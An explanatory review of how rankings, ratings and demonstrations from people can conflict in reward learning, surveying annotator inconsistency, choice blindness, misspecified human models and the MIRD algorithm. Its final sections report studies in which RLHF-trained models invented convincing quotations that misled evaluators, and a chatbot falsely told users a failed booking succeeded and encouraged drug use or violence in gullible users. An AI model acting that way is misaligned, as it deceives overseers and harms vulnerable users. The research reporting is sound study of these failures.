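The model treats the answer that lay people tend to favour as the true one. Lay annotators pick that answer 90 per cent of the time and the doctor picks it 68 per cent, so the doctor appears to be the least reliable annotator. When all five lay annotators choose the same answer, their votes alone give it a probability of more than 99.99 per cent of being true.

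The model fits the data perfectly, so checking the fit wouldn't reveal the mistake. Lay annotators' departures from the popular answer really are independent of one another and of the doctor's choices. More lay annotators, or ratings swayed by the same confident prose, would only increase the model's confidence.

Passonneau and Carpenter report a milder case, in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same difficult names. This raised their agreement but not their accuracy. Ba and colleagues call the equivalent problem in panels of AI judges "correlation collapse". They note that the judges may share training data and stylistic preferences, so they can agree for the same wrong reason.

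A developer needs information from outside the panel to solve this problem. In the medical example, if experts established the answers to 50 representative pairs beforehand, the lay annotators would get about 33 right, while the model predicts 45. That gap is large enough to notice, but only if the 50 pairs include the confident, wrong answers that mislead annotators. Developers often choose test questions with obvious answers, which catch people who click at random but not people who can be fooled by good writing.

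A person whose values differ from the majority's can also get a low reliability score, in the same way as the doctor.

### People who contradict themselves

Confusion matrices model inconsistency as error around a true answer. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled preference to report, and they looked for cases where the same person gave the same thing different scores.

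They began with PRISM, a dataset in which people talked to chatbots and scored the replies from 1 to 100. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly offer of help. Another gave both an 89 and a 15 to the same correct explanation of the rules of geocaching, a treasure-hunting hobby.

The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to an identical prompt and reply from the same model. They classified these by hand:

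| Their explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | The greeting |
| A preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| A mistake in doing the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the question, scored 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

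The classifications depend on what the researchers thought a person could plausibly care about. The researchers acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently, and that they can't tell a missing preference from a very unstable one using scores alone. Context could be a simpler explanation for some of the cases. People gave their PRISM scores mid-conversation, so a stock greeting may have seemed friendly in one conversation and useless in another.

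The 44 cases also can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Their broader estimates of inconsistency among similar pairs in PRISM are 20 per cent in the main results and 55 per cent in a robustness check that uses the same similarity threshold but far more pairs.

The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), had no exact repeats. It contains 15,000 judgments by 100 people about how harmful it would be to answer 150 prompts, which were chosen partly because people were likely to disagree about them. Ghafouri and colleagues identified seven pairs of similar prompts and considered three of them equivalent in meaning. In 16.7 per cent of 281 comparisons between equivalent prompts, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's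 safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that independent checks would strengthen the result.

They claim that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. To measure inconsistency, the researchers had AI models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. They then compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of that person's scores. Annotators counted as inconsistent if their scores varied as much within themes as across them. The measure did not use repeated questions.

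The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Including the inconsistent annotators therefore makes the prompts look safer. Hiring more annotators of both kinds wouldn't correct this, because the inconsistent annotators' scores are lower on average, not just noisier.

The more consistent half isn't necessarily right, because the measure could be partly counting careful distinctions as inconsistency. Someone who considers every question about self-harm dangerous will have steady scores within that theme, while someone who distinguishes between a worried parent and a person asking for methods will have varied scores, even if they would give exactly the same ones a week later.

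The 18.6 per cent figure also needs correcting, because it appears to be the sum of two separate results. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators from the whole group, from the consistent half or from the inconsistent half, and took a majority vote. In the detailed results, using only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent), and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11 (7.3 per cent). Filtering out the inconsistent annotators would then change about one verdict in nine, not nearly one in five. Some of those changes would probably happen with any random half of the annotators, because people were already divided about many of the prompts, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

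Screening annotators by background wouldn't solve the problem, because age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch someone who answers at random but not to separate annotators with similar consistency. With 20 repeats, a consistency of 80 per cent has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

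The repeats would also help measure the noise floor if the developer includes them in every channel. It is still unknown whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent people leads to better reward models.

### Choices that people don't recognise as wrong

Another common safeguard is to have annotators explain their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people would notice if they were explaining a choice they hadn't made.

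Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. People failed to point out the swap in 182 of 200 cases, or 91 per cent. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and had earlier found a rate of 87 per cent when they asked people to choose between photographs of faces and secretly swapped the photographs.

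In one case, a participant preferred an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page then showed the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised that answer as specific and accurate.

But failing to report a swap isn't the same as accepting it. AI raters sorted the explanations by which answer they described:

| Explanation | Share of swaps |
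|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9% |
| Described the answer the person had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped answer | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

People clearly adopted the swapped answer in only about a fifth of their explanations, while a third of the explanations still matched their original choice. Some people may have noticed the swaps and said nothing, since 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of them during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. The experiment shows that people rarely object to a wrong record of their choice, but it is weaker evidence that they had no preference.

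Wu acknowledges that real annotation platforms often keep both answers on the screen and don't require a written reason, and that professional annotators might do better. The reported margin of error, 86 to 94 per cent of swaps undetected, is probably too narrow, because the 200 swaps came from only 50 people.

Developers can't confirm a label by reading the annotator's explanation for it. When people didn't notice a swap, their explanations were as long as the genuine ones and took about as much time to write. A reviewer who read only the explanation of the Lucifer answer would have no reason to doubt that the annotator had chosen it. A stronger check would be to show the annotator both answers again later, in a different order, and ask for a new choice.

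AI judges vary more. When Wu calmly and falsely told 15 models that they had preferred the other answer, nine almost always corrected the mistake, and the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 per cent of the time. Some relied on being able to reread their own reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5 per cent of the time when it had given reasons for its choice, and 51.7 per cent when it had not. Open disagreement changed the models' choices much more often. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better, the median model switched 91 per cent of the time. A second opinion from an AI judge is therefore of little use if the judge can see what the first person thought.

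Wrong labels can also escape notice after training. Wu reversed some of the labels in a set of about 160,000 comparisons and trained reward models on it. With 10 per cent of the labels reversed, one small model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 points, but its preferred answer changed in 11 per cent of pairs. With 30 per cent reversed, accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Reversing the labels of close pairs did far more damage than reversing the same number of clear ones. AI judges also accepted a false account of their choice most readily on close pairs.

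With half of the labels reversed, the training data contained no information about which answers people preferred. The small reward model still gave higher scores to longer answers. When Wu used it to pick the best of 64 answers, the winning score rose with the number of answers, as it would with a working reward model, but the chosen answers were no better than random ones. Wu could detect this only by comparing the model with another reward model trained on the original labels.

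### Errors in the record

A label can also be wrong even when the annotator is careful and the preference is real. UltraFeedback is a large public collection of chatbot answers scored by an AI judge, and many developers have used it to train models. According to Wu, it contained a scoring bug, and the corrected ratings favoured a different answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only when they inspected the data by hand, months after the release. Wu doesn't say whether conflicting scores prompted the inspection.

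Such a bug would probably make a reliability model's results misleading. If the software records everyone's ratings wrongly but their rankings correctly, ratings will look unreliable for every annotator, just as they would if the scale were confusing. If the bug affects only one batch, the people who worked on that batch will look careless. The developer can check whether a bug is responsible by comparing a sample of the stored scores with what the annotators originally entered or, for an AI judge, with the full text of its verdicts. This takes much less time than retraining annotators or redesigning the form, so it makes sense to do it first.

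## When the model of the human is wrong

Two feedback channels can contradict each other even if the annotators are careful, the software records every answer correctly and the system isn't gaming the feedback. The developer may have misread one of them. People choose among options the developer doesn't know about, act out of habits the developer mistakes for preferences, or judge a system by what they expect it to do next.

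### Options the person never considered

Imagine a shopper in front of two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, and the other is cheap and contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, point out that a robot which assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer a liking for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If the robot then showed the shopper both packs, the shopper would probably choose the cheap one, and that ranking would contradict the purchase.

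Demonstrations are more prone to this error than rankings, because a person ranking options sees them on the screen. Metz and colleagues, for example, assume that a demonstrator chose from every possible behaviour, though no real person considers them all.

Freedman and colleagues simulated the error in grid worlds where a robot had to reach a goal quickly without crossing lava. The simulated person always gave the best demonstration they could think of, but the robot was wrong about which ones they had thought of. Some of these errors did no harm on average. When the person's list of options and the robot's version of it both contained the best demonstration, a robot whose version was merely too short lost 0.04 points of reward compared with a robot that knew the true list, and one whose version was too long gained 0.04.

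Losses were much larger when the best demonstration appeared only on the robot's list and the person's list included options that the robot had left out. The average loss was then 2.1 points and the largest was 24.7, in a task where reaching the goal was worth 2. In the worst cases, the person gave the best demonstration they could, but it was the worst on the robot's list. The robot concluded the opposite of the truth, that the person wanted a long walk through lava.

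The robot can easily detect a demonstration that isn't on its list of options, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that it then fall back on some safe behaviour. The other errors can't be detected this way, so a contradictory ranking may be the first sign of them. Freedman and colleagues also suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since this makes the worst case less likely.

### Bias that looks like noise

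Treating a systematic bias as noise can reverse the preference a learner infers. The earlier calculations showed that a wrong noise level can't do this, though it can make one channel outweigh another. In one example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person in a grid world plans at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because a better one is more than four steps away. A learner that assumes the person plans far ahead and sometimes slips at random concludes that the nearby reward must be nearly as good as the distant one, or better. The person would say the distant one is better if asked to compare the two directly.

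In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself. Biased people can be quite informative if the developer knows what the bias is.

### Doing a task and teaching it

People also behave differently when they know somebody is learning from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a literal person, who just does the task, from a pedagogic one, who picks the demonstration that teaches the most.

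Their example is a robot that knows it may use the pavement and wants to find out whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a teacher always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a 50 per cent probability that grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. That probability falls to 33 per cent if the robot assumes a literal person, and to zero if it assumes a teacher. If the person was only out for a walk, a robot that assumed a teacher is certain without good reason, and the person's feedback will appear contradictory if they later say that both routes are fine.

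Milli and Dragan prove that a robot never does better by mistaking a literal person for a teacher than by mistaking a teacher for a literal person, and it usually does worse. When the person is literal, reading them literally is by definition the best response, so reading them as a teacher can't be better. If the person then starts to teach, this can only help a robot that reads them literally, because the teaching is designed for that robot.

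The proof assumes that people teach as the model predicts. Milli and Dragan checked this assumption against an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through grids of coloured tiles, either just for their own points or also to teach someone else which colours were safe. The literal reading did better in both groups, although the difference was not significant for the people who were teaching. One reason is that only 70 per cent of the teachers fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. In simulations with this mixture, accuracy fell to 90 per cent for the robot that used the teaching model, which explains only part of the gap.

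Switching to a human model that predicts behaviour better didn't help. Milli and Dragan construct a case in which one model gives nine observations four times the probability that another does, but gives their true causes a probability of 12.5 per cent, against 14.8 per cent for the other. A model could therefore pass a posterior predictive check while inferring the reward less accurately than one that failed.

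Teaching can also make demonstrations conflict with rankings. Some participants who were teaching walked in loops over safe tiles to show that the tiles were safe. A developer who thought they enjoyed the loops would be puzzled when the same people ranked the direct route higher. Similarly, an annotator writing a model answer may include a warning, a source and a follow-up question to show that all three are welcome, but prefer a shorter answer as a reader.

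### Missing features

Sometimes every reward the developer is considering is wrong, because they all leave out something people care about. Suppose people want accurate answers, but the learner can measure only length. The doctors' accurate answers are short, while the system's are long because it makes most of its mistakes when it skips details. The learner infers from the demonstrations that short answers are better, and from the rankings that long ones are. Everyone wanted accuracy, so the conflict would disappear if the learner could measure it.

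*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) presents a way for a robot to notice such gaps. The usual methods track which candidate reward is most likely, but not whether any of the candidates is good. Here the robot also estimates how well its best candidate explains the person's behavior, and uses that estimate to decide how much to learn from the behavior. In the Boltzmann model, a poor explanation shows up as a low β. For example, if someone keeps pushing a robot arm away from a laptop and the robot has no concept of laptops, the person will look irrational. The researchers demonstrated the method on a seven-joint arm, using demonstrations and physical corrections.

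A clumsy person also has a low β, but their pushes go in different directions, while someone protecting a laptop makes the same "mistake" every time. The method could still miss the gap in the length example. Length predicts accuracy well within each channel, so neither the doctors nor the annotators would look irrational. Only comparing the channels would reveal that something was missing.

### Beliefs about what the system can do

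An annotator who ranks two outputs may be thinking about what the system will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road away from it. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road, and someone who doubts it will prefer the long one, even if they both weigh time against safety in the same way. A skilled driver might well demonstrate the cliff road and then rank the long road higher for the car, which is a strict reversal even though the driver has made no mistake.

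Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect rankings. They asked people to compare pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and the other leaving more room for error. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, though, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The researchers also analysed only 138 of their 259 participants, and only answers given with extreme confidence.

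In a simulation with a cliff, researchers varied how often the system made random moves and how often the annotators expected it to. When half of the moves were random, annotators who knew this produced a better system (an average score of −7.4) than annotators who expected perfection (−8.5). But when a tenth of the moves were random, annotators who expected perfection produced the better system, scoring 3.1 compared with 1.5 for those with the correct belief.

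Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about a system's limitations, or showing them its current behaviour from time to time. This would also make drift in the conflict rate easier to interpret. As a system improves, people may become more willing to trust it with risky behaviour, so their rankings can change while their values and demonstrations stay the same.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue more generally that models of humans must vary by person and situation, and change over time. A doctor may check a system's information more carefully than someone using an assistant on their phone, so a model with the same settings for everyone will be wrong about some people.

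### Four flights

Developers may know that they have misread one of two feedback channels without knowing which. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the system then become less certain, keeping both readings and some compromises between them open until it can learn more.

They describe an assistant booking a flight for Alice. She has said she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually booked cheap ones. The assistant turns her statement into weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, and her past bookings into weights of −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The table shows the reward of four flights under each set of weights and under two compromises between them.

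| Weights (dollar, hour) | $1, 9 hours | $2, 5 hours | $6, 2 hours | $9, 1 hour | Best flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9, −1 (her bookings) | −18 | −23 | −56 | −82 | $1 |
| −5, −5 | −50 | −35 | −40 | −50 | $2 |
| −3, −7 | −66 | −41 | −32 | −34 | $6 |
| −1, −9 (her request) | −82 | −47 | −24 | −18 | $9 |

The choice depends only on how many dollars an hour is worth to Alice. The $1 flight saves a dollar over the $2 flight but takes four hours longer, so it is best only if she values an hour at less than 25 cents. The $2 flight is best from 25 cents to $1.33 an hour, the $6 flight from $1.33 to $3, and the $9 flight above that. Her bookings imply 11 cents an hour and her request implies $9. Any of the four flights could therefore be right, so it is sensible to ask her.

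Multiplying the likelihoods gives a very different result. The standard version that Krasheninnikov and colleagues use for comparison assumes that each source reports the true weights with random errors of about 1. The product is centred on (−5, −5), with a standard deviation of only 0.7 for each weight. This makes the $2 flight 92 per cent likely to be best, although neither source recommends it. The $9 flight has a chance of about four in a million, and the $1 flight even less. The standard deviation would also have been 0.7 if the two sources had agreed perfectly, so an assistant looking at its own uncertainty would have no reason to ask.

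### Four requirements and an algorithm

Krasheninnikov and colleagues set out four properties that a better distribution over rewards should have:

1. It should allow for separate errors in each feature. If her bookings are right about price and her request is right about time, the true weights are (−9, −9), so that combination needs a reasonable probability.
2. It should include the trade-offs between the two sources, such as those that make the $2 and $6 flights best.
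3. It should stay informative. If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too, or the system will never dare to do anything.
4. It should be balanced, so that the behaviour each source recommends comes up about equally often, even if one source happens to use larger numbers.

Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviours instead of weights. It draws a random share, say 30 per cent, and simulates that share of a set of behaviours with a system pursuing the first reward and the rest with a system pursuing the second. It then treats the set as demonstrations by one person and finds the reward that best explains them. It repeats this many times with different shares to build the distribution.

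Every reward in the distribution leads, on average, to a mixture of the two original behaviours. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use this to prove that acting on any of these rewards is at least as good as acting on the worse of the two sources. MIRD has the third and fourth properties but lacks the first, and it lacks the second when the sources conflict on more than one feature.

The flights are such a case. Suppose MIRD simulates trips split evenly between the $1 and $9 flights. The dollars and hours add up to 10 for each of those flights, but to only 7 and 8 for the two in between. The only explanation for someone repeatedly choosing the flights with higher totals is that they enjoy spending money and sitting on planes. The resulting reward still picks the $1 or the $9 flight, as the theorem guarantees, but it would be a bad guide for choosing from any other set of flights.

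A variant called MIRD-IF avoids this by also simulating every combination of the two sources' weights. With (−9, −9) and (−1, −1), an hour is worth a dollar, so both combinations lead to the $2 flight. When the variant then fits an even mixture of $2 and $9 trips, the $6 flight comes out best. All four flights therefore remain possible. MIRD-IF has the first, second and fourth properties but only a weak form of the third, because it treats the sources as agreeing only if every combination of their weights leads to the same behaviour.

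### Tests in a simulated kitchen

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the two algorithms with five simpler methods in a small kitchen simulation. A robot could turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but it couldn't undo any of these steps. The robot's planner avoided actions that would rule out something a person might want.

In one test, the first source gave cake a value of 3, the second gave toast a value of 3, and both gave pasta a value of 1. If each source is wrong about its highest-valued food, the person wants only pasta, and the robot should leave the flour alone. The robot left it alone when using MIRD-IF. When using MIRD, it made dough, because a system following either source would make cake or toast and never pasta.

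The researchers then scored the same situation by the opposite standard, which assumes that at least one source is right about what to cook, so pasta is irrelevant and making dough is useful progress. MIRD now passed and MIRD-IF failed, though neither behaved differently. A method that guards against more kinds of error must also hesitate more often, and the feedback doesn't determine how often it should.

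When both sources favoured cake, every method made it except multiplying the likelihoods, which left about a 22 per cent chance that the person disliked cake. Multiplication was therefore overconfident about the flights, where the sources conflicted, and underconfident about the cake, where they agreed. When one source valued toast at 1 and the other valued cake at much less, MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favour toast just because its value was larger, though they sometimes did nothing.

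The kitchen is tiny, and the robot had an exact model of how it worked. In a realistic setting, explaining a set of behaviours could be far too slow to repeat for every sample. The researchers also didn't test whether a robot with the wider distribution asks better questions, which is much of the reason for wanting that distribution. MIRD also can't protect against an error that both sources share. If both lead to the same bad behaviour, the third property makes the system confident in it.

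### Harmless and harmful errors

Some errors in the human model are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyzes what a learner would conclude from unlimited demonstrations if its human model were wrong. If people follow the Boltzmann model and the developer gets only β wrong, the learner still ranks every policy correctly. When people follow that model, no other error is guaranteed to leave the whole ranking correct.

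A developer who only needs the system to find the best behaviour can tolerate more error in the model of the human. People only need to choose the best action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. But if the model assumes people never make mistakes, the developer can't tolerate any error in it.

The result about β is consistent with the finding by Ghosal and colleagues that overestimating β does great harm, because they had only a handful of demonstrations and rankings to learn from. But it means a statistical test can flag a harmless difference. If demonstrators are twice as reliable as the developer assumes, the weights learned from their demonstrations will be twice as large as those learned from rankings. With enough data, node-splitting or the J test would detect this difference. Comparing the signs and ratios of the weights instead of their sizes avoids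 this false alarm.

Errors about patience can lead a learner to infer the wrong rewards. Nearly every human model needs the correct discount rate, which says how much less people value a reward that comes later. Suppose a person loses 20 per cent of the value of a reward with every step of delay. They will take 1 point now over 2 points in five steps, because the delayed points are worth only about 0.66 to them now. A learner that assumes perfect patience concludes that the first reward is larger. Shown both rewards side by side, the same person picks the 2 points, so the two channels are in strict reversal. Skalse and Abate note that researchers usually choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily.

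Their theorems require exactly the right order or exactly the right best behaviour, though they expect a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct results. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that an adversary could construct a tiny bias that causes an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so improving the model is worth the effort.

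### Why behaviour can't separate values from mistakes

The most pessimistic result concerns a learner that tries to learn the human model along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the rule that turns a person's reward into behaviour a planner. They prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

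Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations, which is how scientists usually reject such contrived ones, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program. Any full explanation has to be at least about as long as a description of the behaviour itself, and some absurd explanations are hardly longer than that. One is that the person wants nothing and just acts that way. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly. A sensible explanation also has an equally simple opposite, in which the person has reversed values and reliably fails to act on them.

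They also argue, without a formal proof, that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to specify people's biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for wine or chocolate.

Their example is a game of poker. Alice holds a full house. Bob is betting very confidently, but he can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out the odds. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he will. The two motives assign exactly opposite rewards to the outcome but lead to the same move.

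### Asking people what they want

Asking Alice what she wants doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers everything a person would do in every situation, including answering questions. Someone who wants to lose and always does the opposite of what they want will play to win and also say that they want to win. Rankings and ratings give the planner more behaviour to explain, but the absurd explanations can still fit it. In this sense a second channel only adds another assumption, such as that people tell the truth about what they prefer.

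In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) say the theorem applies to a learner that infers the reward and the human model at the same time from a single stream of data. A developer could separate the two steps by first studying how people behave when their reward is known. This approach avoids the theorem, but it assumes that people behave the same way when nobody has told them what to want. Skalse and Abate mention an earlier two-step attempt that met serious practical difficulties.

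The extra assumption is still useful, because a developer can discover that two assumptions are not both true. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) treats each piece of feedback as a constraint on the possible rewards and keeps only the rewards that satisfy every constraint. If the developer misreads one channel, its constraint may exclude the true reward. The remaining set may then contain only wrong rewards, which nobody would notice, or be empty, which would show that at least one assumption is false. An empty set is much less likely with a single channel.

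Alice's case would work the same way. Suppose the developer assumes that players judge hands by the odds and that people answer questions about their wishes honestly. If Alice calls and then says she hoped Bob would win, at least one of the assumptions is false. If she says she wanted the money, the assumptions have passed a test they could have failed, although a dishonest Alice would have given the same answer.

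This works only if the developer chooses the human models before looking for conflicts. A developer who can choose any model afterwards can explain away every contradiction, for instance by deciding that Alice was joking. A developer who changes a human model because of a conflict should test the new model on fresh feedback, since it was chosen to fit the old feedback.

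## When a system learns to win approval in one channel

Careless annotators and wrong models of humans can make channels conflict even if nobody trains a system on the feedback. Gamed feedback comes from training, and it looks like steady improvement in the training channel. Another channel will show the problem only if the same tricks don't work there.

### Reports from more than one place

Everitt and colleagues' household robot can't tell from its sensor whether the shower is a good place to stand or the sensor is broken there. They prove that a robot that treats each reading as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly as one that tries to maximise the readings. This is true even if high rewards are common, the robot can go anywhere and at most two places give false readings. With no way to find out which readings are false, the robot ends up favouring one particular reading,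 and the place that produces it may be the worst of all.

The robot gets a reading for each place only while it is there, so nothing contradicts a falsely high reading. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which the robot also gets reports about places it isn't in. These reports can come from a supervisor's behaviour, stories about how people live, and occasional careful evaluations.

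Their smallest example has two places, each with a reward of 0 or 1. At most one place is corrupt, which means the robot may receive false reports there. In both places, the robot receives the report that the first place is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. This report must be true, because if it were false, both places would be corrupt. A robot that learns only about the place it is in would read 0 in the first and 1 in the second. It could rule out only one of the four possible combinations, 1 for the first place and 0 for the second, because only that one requires two false readings.

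The general result assumes that the designers know of some safe places, where every report is true, or that at most q places are corrupt. The robot can then learn the true reward of any place that is reported on from a safe place or from more than 2q places. In the second case, at most q of the reports are false, so most are true. The robot therefore needs reports from three places if one place may be corrupt, and from five if two may be.

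In the example with two places, two reports are enough only because they agree. If one report had put the second place at 1 and the other at 0, the reports would have shown that one of them was false, but not which. A developer comparing rankings with ratings is in the same position. Agreement between the two channels proves that they are right only if the developer can assume that at most one of them is wrong.

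Everitt and colleagues think this assumption suits faulty sensors, because a short circuit in the shower doesn't affect reports from the kitchen. They think it suits irrational supervisors and mistaken evaluations less well. If all the sources are wrong in the same way, the robot receives reports that agree, just as it would if the sources were all correct.

### Readers who accepted more wrong answers

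In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how training on approval affects people's ability to spot mistakes. In a reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In a programming task, another small model wrote code. Several people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the reading questions, and each programming problem came with about 34 tests to check the code.

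The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on users' comparisons from Chatbot Arena and one on people's judgments of arguments in the same task. For programming, code earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who had typically written two or three simple tests.

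Afterwards, 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
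|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena comparisons | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments from the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed, but evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by up to 24.1 points in reading and by 18.3 points in programming. These figures cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators put in no less effort after training. They used the full three minutes for both sets of reading answers, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

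The evaluators' comments suggest how the models won approval. Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented quotations and statistics more convincing. The programs written after training were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the program written after training passed 27 per cent of the official tests, compared with 58 per cent for the earlier one, yet it passed every test the evaluators wrote.

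The Chatbot Arena result is the most worrying for a test based on disagreement. The reward came from website users' rankings, while the approval came from ratings by different people, who recorded how confident they were that a single output was correct, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 25. The model's tricks apparently worked on both groups and in both channels, and only comparison with the answer key revealed the problem. Although Wen and colleagues didn't set out to compare channels, their design suggests that a developer who checked rankings against ratings would have seen both improve together.

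A detector that read the model's internal activity did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment. The same approach had achieved an AUROC of 99.3 per cent on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### A challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs may explain much of the result. The texts in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the text, so it couldn't have identified a right answer. The system therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and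 colleagues repeated the training, their models chose the same option about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

They then corrected one of the three settings, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They used a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full text, and had the system reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and the gaming disappeared. When they shortened the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the system didn't improve, but it can't be the only reason accuracy fell in the original experiment.

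Chandna and colleagues also found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems. It limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to check. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often can't check everything either. Chandna and colleagues objected that the original paper doesn't mention this and that most developers would treat it as a bug.

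The human evaluators did accept more wrong answers, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that part of the study, so their critique doesn't overturn this result. It does weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such an effect. The experiment is better read as an example of the gaming that occurs when a system can't do the task and its reward model can't check the work. Developers might therefore look for gaming first on such tasks, for example questions about documents too long for the system to read.

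Chandna and colleagues have no doubt that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They add that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback, most famously in a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### Two users in a hundred

A system usually has little information about individual annotators, so it has to find tricks that work on most of them. Users reveal much more about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether a chatbot could learn to exploit only the users who are susceptible to manipulation. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more of what had earned a thumbs-up.

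When all the simulated users rewarded harmful behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. In one setting, it had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and the users couldn't see the error. They disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist. Only 2 per cent of them would reward it for encouraging behavior such as drug use or violence, and their descriptions included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage such behavior in those users and gave everyone else proper advice. The researchers got the same result with other differences between the two groups, so the hints about gullibility weren't essential.

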